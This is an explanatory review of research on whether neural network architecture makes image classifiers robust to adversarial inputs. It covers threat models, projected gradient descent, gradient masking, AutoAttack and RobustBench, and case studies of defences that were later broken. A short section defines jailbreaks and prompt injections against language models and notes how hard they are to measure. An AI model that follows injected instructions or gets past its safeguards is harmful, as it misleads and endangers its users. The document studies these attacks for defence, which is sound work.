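# Does Architecture Make Large Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Inputs?

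## What is adversarial robustness, and where could architecture come in?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that neural networks classified correctly and made changes that a person could hardly see. They got a wrong label for every image they tried, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, to produce a wrong or unwanted output.

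A neural network results from two sets of choices, its architecture and its training recipe. The architecture is the network's fixed design: the layers, the connections between them, the activation functions (simple nonlinear operations applied to each layer's sums) and the way the input becomes numbers. The training recipe is how the network acquires its weights, the adjustable numbers inside those layers. It includes the data, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the schedule. Most work on robustness has focused on the recipe. It is harder to tell whether architecture can also help, because testing an architecture requires choosing a recipe too. To separate their effects, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) combines 40 pretrained networks with two losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, for a total of 1,440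 training configurations.

In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits in half, trained two networks with different layer widths on one half, and trained a copy of the first design on the other half. They altered test images until the first network got every one wrong, then enlarged the alterations a little. The network with different widths misclassified 98% of the resulting images, and the copy trained on different data misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3%. Changing the training data therefore reduced errors more than changing the layer widths did. But the networks were tiny and their designs differed only in width, so this is only weak evidence about architecture in general.

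### What the attacker may do

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may change the input without limit, because that attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has access to the architecture, the weights and the gradients (how much the loss changes with a small change in each input value), because a designer cannot count on keeping a defence secret.

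What the attacker may change comes down to a measure of distance and a limit. Write x for the original image, as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and δ for the list of changes. Two measures of the size of δ dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value separately, and the attacker can change every value at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. The size of the limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

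Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects both for 186 networks from RobustBench. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

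| Dataset | Budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The last column compares each network with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture or, for about half of them, with the most similar network that has a known score. The robust network has lower clean accuracy in every row. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at the 8/255 budget reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the attack changes its answer from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 test images.

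A perfect robust score may not be the right target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people scored only around 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. The budget is only a rough stand-in for "the picture still shows the same thing". Carlini and colleagues defend it anyway, arguing that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a network would withstand a realistic attacker.

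### How small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants a higher score, with a budget of ε = 8/255, raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative one by ε. Each change moves the score by about 0.0003. But all of them push the same way, and together they come to

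ε × Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

A picture with a score of −0.5 ends up at +0.46 and changes class. (An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would let the attacker move the same score by at most 0.28, so the two standard CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equally severe.)

Random noise has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the effects would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, networks still recognised about half of a set of digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, does not accept resistance to random corruption as evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around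 the particular defence.

The worked example follows an argument from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than before. They extended the argument to deep networks, whose popular building blocks behave almost linearly over wide ranges because that makes them easy to train. They argued that this also makes them easy to attack.

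That is a claim about architecture, and they tried to act on it by using radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a stored point. A shallow one misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%. Deeper models with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack trained badly.

Later measurements are evidence against linearity as the full cause. Networks with standard piecewise-linear activations divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were right, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The example still explains why having many inputs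 helps an attacker, but it doesn't show that a less linear design would be safer.

### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues made another point that has held up better. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with a hidden layer can, in principle, represent a function that stays constant around every training image and still assigns different labels to different images. However, ordinary training does not favor such a function.

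Adversarial training supplies the reason: it trains the network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the minimisation outside, finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

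Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
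4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then use the resulting image to update the weights.

For the linear classifier above, a single step of size ε from the original image gives the worst case. An attack on a deep network needs several steps because the gradient changes along the way. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training lowered their network's clean accuracy to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training, and its robust accuracy against a 20-step version of the attack was 45.8%. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, ten-step training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

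### Three ways architecture could matter

Most architectural comparisons in this field involve two families. One is the convolutional network, which slides the same small grids of weights across an image, so that each unit responds to a small patch of the layer below. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as having a built-in bias towards local neighbourhoods.

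A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of text, and each token draws information from the others through an operation called attention. When Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied transformers to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the tokens were square patches of the image. Transformers lack several of the assumptions about images that convolution builds in, and *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) links this to their need for very large training sets before they match or beat convolutional networks.

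An architecture could improve robustness by limiting how much a perturbation grows as it passes through the network, or by making adversarial training more effective. It could also make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, which would not make the network more robust.

The growth of a perturbation has an exact measure. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

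‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, or in other words the largest factor by which f can magnify a change. For the linear classifier under the ℓ∞ measure it is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72. For a deep network the constants of the layers multiply, and the product is an upper limit for the whole. Szegedy and colleagues computed limits for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network of 2012, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together they come to roughly 790,000, before counting the normalisation layers.

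A limit that large doesn't show whether the network is robust, because the network's actual sensitivity may be far below it, but a small enough limit does guarantee robustness. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the condition. If L is the Lipschitz constant and the margin is the gap between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's, no ℓ2 change smaller than margin/(√2·L) can alter the label. With a margin of 1 and a constant of 1, that radius is 0.71, well above the standard budget of 0.5. With a constant of 790,000, it is less than a millionth. The radius depends on the ratio of margin to constant, so dividing all the scores by a thousand doesn't make the network more robust, because it shrinks both equally.

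Architecture can also affect robustness through training. Mądry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the lowest loss adversarial training can reach depends entirely on the architecture. When they repeatedly doubled the size of a small digit-recognition network, that loss fell. The smallest networks, when trained against strong attacks, assigned every image to the same class, though ordinary training could make them accurate. Size is the crudest feature of an architecture, and larger networks take more computation to run. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) makes a more specific change, altering the activations of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, while keeping the adversarial training the same. Accuracy under an ensemble of attacks on CIFAR-10 rose by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of accuracy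 on unaltered images.

Designs that only hide their adversarial examples have caused the most confusion. PGD uses gradients to find adversarial examples, so a layer that makes the gradients useless will stop PGD without removing the examples. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

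### The same question for language models

An attacker targeting a language model changes words instead of pixels. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and draws out harmful content. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them. Such attacks work on current systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

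Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a "small" change to a prompt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this to the goal of the defence. For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input, so an attack on a picture of a cat is only interesting if the picture still shows a cat, and a limit on pixel changes captures that tolerably well. A model that must never give out instructions for a weapon has to follow that rule for every input, so the distance from an original prompt is irrelevant. Researchers could impose an artificial limit, such as a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen to study attackers without one.

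The tools also carry over poorly to text. Text consists of separate tokens, so a small step along a gradient usually gives a value that matches no token and can't be typed. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, adds that a language model generates its output one token at a time, each depending on those before, and considers formal measures of robustness for such models underdeveloped. Judging whether an attack has worked is also difficult because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, it requires comparing distributions of possible responses. Instead of robust accuracy, researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

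An architecture might still limit how much untrusted text influences the output, for instance by marking that text internally, or it might make training against attacks more effective. It might also only make attacks harder to find. This is easier to mistake for security with text than it was with images, because automatic search over text is already weak. Rando and colleagues found that people writing attacks by hand still did better than automatic search.

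## How is a claim of robust architecture tested?

Strictly speaking, the robust accuracy of an image classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no known method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers therefore attack the network and count the images that survive. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that this count is only an upper limit on the true figure. If an attack changes an image's label while respecting the budget, that is a definite failure. If the label holds, the attack may simply have been too weak. (A certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the network, gives a lower limit instead.)

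A design can make an attack fail even though the network still has adversarial examples. This is much easier than removing the examples, and designers often do it by accident, so most of the effort in testing goes into ruling it out.

### How a gradient becomes useless

In gradient masking, the gradient that an attack follows may be flat, shattered or random.

Flat gradients often come from overconfidence. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 4 and 2. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns these scores into probabilities, and the top class gets 0.997. The gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 1, so it is small here, but PGD still works because it uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label of any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the top probability is now so close to 1 that the computer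 stores it as 1. The gradient then comes out as zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

Shattered gradients come from layers whose output jumps. Suppose we put a rounding layer in front of the linear classifier from the previous section, whose score an attacker could shift by 0.96. The layer rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 8/255. Its output is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the layer gives no protection, because an attacker who moves every value by 8/255 moves it by exactly one level and still shifts the score by 0.96.

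Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard answer, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network as built to get its output, but uses a smooth approximation of the layer that blocks the gradient when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can return the value unchanged, since a rounded value is close to the original. The gradient is then the classifier's weights, and a single step finds the worst case. The approximation should be used only in the gradient computation, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward direction, their attacks became many times less effective or failed completely.

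Random gradients arise when a network adds noise to its input or transforms it at random, because each run then gives a different gradient. The attacker's answer is to average. If t is a random transformation,

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

so the average of n gradients, each with fresh randomness, estimates the gradient of the network's average behaviour. The name for this is expectation over transformation (EOT). The error in the average shrinks as 1/√n, so a hundred runs cut it tenfold, at a hundred times the cost. Designs that run an optimisation loop inside the network cause yet another problem. They behave like extremely deep networks, whose gradients vanish or explode, and attackers get around this by rewriting the search in terms of a different variable.

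A single harmless-looking operation can make a defence appear robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence that passed its scores through log(exp(y)). Mathematically this equals y, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once they removed it.

### Signs of a bad test

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a white-box attack isn't working properly. One is that a black-box attack does better, since a white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker, who sees only the network's outputs, can do. Other signs are that one large step beats many small ones, or that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. Attacks should also succeed more often as the budget grows, and always succeed when the budget is unlimited.

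Tramèr and colleagues found a clear case of that last symptom. The test of one defence included attacks that could change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, but the attacks still did not reduce accuracy to zero.

A test can show none of these symptoms and still be wrong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complain that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, particularly for networks that inject noise. The list doesn't describe every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues said when they published it.

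### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own network with PGD have to choose a step size, a loss and a number of steps, and poor choices make the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and the network fails on an image if any of them succeeds.

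1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. It catches networks that survived only because of a badly chosen step size.
2. Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn. It catches overconfident networks.
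3. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget. It relies on gradients of the scores themselves and works on some networks that defeat PGD.
4. Square Attack uses random search, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and no gradients at all. It catches shattered gradients.

The DLR loss, in its simplest form, is

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

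For the scores 10, 4 and 2, it equals −6/8, or −0.75. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change this value, so inflating the scores no longer hides the gradient.

One attack is not enough to test a claim of robustness, as three of the networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 show. All three were tested at a budget of about 8/255, and the figures are the percentages of images that stay correctly classified.

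| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| A network with overconfident scores | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

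On the adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, and the black-box attack is weaker, as expected. On the overconfident network, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples. On k-winners-take-all, a design with deliberately shattered gradients, FAB fails completely. The black-box attack beats all the others there, which is one of the warning signs above.

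Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence but don't claim it is the ultimate attack. Its settings are fixed in advance, so it can't include a smooth approximation for a layer invented later.

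The loss an attack uses can change measured robustness even for networks with usable gradients. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a CIFAR-100 network with different versions of Auto-PGD. Its robust accuracy was 44.06% under the plain cross-entropy version and 38.81% under the targeted DLR version, which took almost six times as long. Their own hybrid starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. It reached 38.94% in about the same time as the plain cross-entropy version. Changing only the attack can therefore move the result by about five points, roughly the gain that the previous section reported for a change of activations.

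RobustBench is a leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on submitters' figures. They also publish lower figures when somebody finds a stronger attack, and AutoAttack flags its own results when they look unreliable. The maintainers exclude networks that have zero gradients, randomness, or an internal optimisation loop, because these features usually make attacks harder without making the network more robust, and no standard test handles them well. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues admit that this biases the leaderboard. The bias is considerable for architecture, because the rules exclude many of the unusual designs.

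### A failed design: k-winners-take-all

After many defences were broken in 2018, testing improved, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with some test against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, including ensembles and a new activation function, and circumvented all of them without new techniques. The original papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

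*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) defines the new activation function, k-winners-take-all, over a whole layer at once. In a layer with N outputs, the k largest keep their values and the rest become zero, where k is γN rounded down. With 512 outputs and γ = 0.1, 51 keep their values. A tiny change to the image can push one output out of the top 51 and let another in, which makes the network's scores jump. Its designers wanted these jumps because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the scores along a random direction, they saw repeated jumps within a 0.1% change to the input.

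The designers reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They also claimed an advantage against black-box attacks. As *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) observes, this would have made theirs the first defence in which gradient masking stopped both white-box and black-box attacks. But the black-box test was weak. It used adversarial images built on a separately trained copy of the network, which might not fool the original. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

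Their own attack smoothed out the jumps. At each of 100 steps, it averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image and followed the average. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. With the same adversarial training, a network with an ordinary activation would have kept far more of its accuracy under attack, so k-winners-take-all had made adversarial training less effective. This was probably because masking defeated the attack used during training, so the network never learned from good adversarial examples.

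### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed an architecture that combines three ideas and appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training.

The first layer receives several versions of the image at once. For CIFAR, these are copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged to the same size and stacked, so the network has twelve input channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a small random shift, and random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye.

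The network also classifies the image at many depths. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152 and found that an attack on the final output mostly did not change the earlier layers' classifications. When an attack caused the last layer to classify a picture of a dog as a car, the classifier halfway through the network still classified it as a dog. They treated the layers as an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one classification.

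CrossMax, the rule for combining their answers, has to stop one fooled layer from outvoting the rest. Suppose two layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (4, 1) and (3, 1), and an attacked third layer gives (0, 20). A plain average picks "dog". CrossMax works as follows:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of its scores. This gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0).
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers. Here both are already 0, so nothing changes.
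3. For each class, take the middle value (or, in the full design, the third-highest). "Cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets −2, so "cat" wins.

An ensemble of three such networks scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 at the 8/255 budget, under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks. The best adversarially trained entries on RobustBench scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the ensemble's scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. Attacks on the network also produced images in which a person could see features of the target class, as earlier work had found for networks that really were robust.

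The results already called for some caution, because the CIFAR-10 figures rest on 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The headline numbers also seem to come from running the attacked images through the network again with fresh noise. The same table lists 37.3% accuracy for CIFAR-100 after both gradient attacks, which is below the best RobustBench entry. The network also uses randomness, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it from the leaderboard, where it was supposed to rank first.

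Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it. When they plotted the loss around a test image, it was full of spikes. To check the original test, they also rebuilt the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The test found these examples only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim.

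CrossMax turned out to be the main obstacle. It passes on one layer's score per class, and which layer that is changes as the attacker alters the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this cat-and-mouse effect as an advantage. Zhang and colleagues got past it by replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that version, and carrying the adversarial images over to the real network. They then averaged gradients over the randomness, took a few more steps on the full defence, and repeated that last stage several times. Robust accuracy fell at every step, as measured on 100 test images:

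| Attack, each row adding to the one above | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (for comparison) | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Extra steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The abstract reported a fall from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The final figures were wrong, and Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the attack's repeated rounds. Within each round, the code kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each new round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the changes accumulated. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255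 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255, which is twenty times the limit and enough noise to obscure the image.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the paper, and the revised figures are 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They admit the bug at the start of the new version, cite Fort's note and thank Fort for finding the bug, so Fort's discovery prompted the revision. Fort made the discovery before the note, which is dated 22 January 2025. The first author had conceded the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, did so in public two days later.

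Even the corrected results support little of the original claim. On CIFAR-10, 11% is about what guessing would score. On CIFAR-100, 14% is well above guessing but less than half the RobustBench average of 32%. Fort reports a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used the public demonstration code. The higher figure may well reflect a real difference between the networks, but it is an upper limit from an attack built by the defence's own designer, and it is still less than half of the 48% originally claimed. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had found a similar attack at the same time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the case against the defence never depended on the faulty code alone.

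Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience mostly agreed with the network when given a short list of classes. Two chosen images are weak evidence, but the argument is reasonable. People in the small study from the previous section also got about one attacked image in ten wrong, though that error rate is too low to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

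The bug would have been easy to catch, because an attack outputs a set of images, and anyone can subtract the originals and look at the largest difference. There is no such simple check for a defence, so Zhang and colleagues want strong evidence for any new defence that revives ideas with a record of failure.

### Comparing two architectures fairly

Suppose a new design survives every adaptive attack that anyone can think of. It may still owe its score to its size or its training. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results show how large those effects are. They tested several Wide ResNets, which are ResNets with extra units in each layer, on CIFAR-100 under nearly identical attacks:

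| Network | Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | Older | 62.40% | 32.09% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | Newer | 72.58% | 38.81% |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers and wider | Newer | 75.22% | 42.70% |

A better training recipe added 6.7 points to the same architecture, and a larger network added another 3.9. The larger network also took five times as long to attack. A researcher who compares networks without matching their training recipes and sizes could easily attribute either gain to a new layer.

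A matched comparison therefore holds both parameter count and compute constant. Networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute. A convolution, for example, does a lot of arithmetic with few parameters because it reuses the same weights at every position in the image. Researchers also need to tune each architecture separately, with equal effort, because a learning rate chosen for ResNets may suit another design badly. The training data have to match too. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench's ℓ∞ list used extra data, and the leaderboard marks them because extra data give a clear advantage. This is one reason why the top-ranked network doesn't necessarily have the best architecture.

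A difference in measured robust accuracy can also be due to chance. For a robust accuracy of p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, that is 0.5 points on CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000 images and 4.4 points on 128 images. This accounts only for the choice of test images. Training the same network again from a different random seed also gives different weights and a somewhat different score, so a small gain is weak evidence if each architecture was trained only once.

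The last control is clean accuracy. A network that labels every picture a cat is immune to attack, but its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both only 10%. Less extreme designs can also trade accuracy on ordinary images for robustness, and a paper that reports only robust accuracy doesn't show this loss. In the table from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* in the previous section, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture.

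The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 network at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scores 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same stand-in an identical score on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. Using only networks whose stand-in has exactly the same architecture avoids the problem and gives an average gap of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, though only ten networks have such a match. The average gap for exact matches is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget, and 8.5 on ImageNet.

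Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from published figures instead of retraining them, so their training recipes vary. For many of the ImageNet networks, the benchmark uses scores from the original recipes even where better ones exist, which probably makes the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is. RobustBench also has no networks newer than 2024. Still, only two of the 184 networks with a matched baseline beat its accuracy, each by less than half a point. A new architecture that is robust without losing accuracy would be a rare exception, so a claim to have found one needs strong evidence.

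### Can a score do without attacks?

Attacks are slow, and their results hold only for the budget and norm the tester chose. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose supplementing attacks with a measure called Structural Gradient Alignment. For each of a few unlabelled images, it computes one gradient of the network's loss, marks where the gradient changes sharply, and compares those places with the edges in the image. The idea is that a robust network is sensitive mainly to visible structure such as outlines, and a fragile one to scattered pixels.

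Using ten images per network, the measure ranked 14 classifiers in 18.2 seconds, while AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for one large network and 1,000 images. Across 38 systems, some of which process both images and text, the measure ordered pairs the same way as an attack-based ranking about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That leaves about one pair in six in the wrong order, and pairs of architectures that differ by a few points are probably the hardest to rank. The reference rankings also come from PGD and AutoAttack, so agreement with them can't show that the measure would detect an error those attacks share. Wang and colleagues present the measure as a first screen before fuller testing and say its theoretical connection to robustness remains open.

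A more specific worry for a new architecture is that the measure relies on the gradient, which masking corrupts. Wang and colleagues suggest that changing a network to raise its score may also make it more robust. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is evidence against relying on that. Its network's gradients traced recognisable features of the target class, which is close to what the measure rewards, but the network lost most of its claimed robustness under an attack designed for it.

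## Which building blocks of image networks help?

Most studies of single components start from a residual network, or ResNet, and change one part while keeping the adversarial training the same. A ResNet begins with a stem, a layer or two that shrinks the image and turns its three colour values into dozens of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing where some learned pattern appears. Three or four stages follow the stem, each a stack of blocks. A block runs its input through two or three convolutions, with normalisation and activation functions in between, and adds the result to that input. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is its number of channels.

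In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues changed four parts of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, one after another. They kept the network at about 26 million parameters, trained each version three times on ImageNet, and attacked each one with ten-step PGD at a budget of 4/255.

| Change, each row adding to the one above | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
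|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% | |
| Depth and width of the stages | 57.85% | 33.87% | +3.28 |
| Stem | 58.00% | 34.90% | +1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% | +1.53 |
| Smooth activation function | 62.02% | 39.65% | +3.22 |

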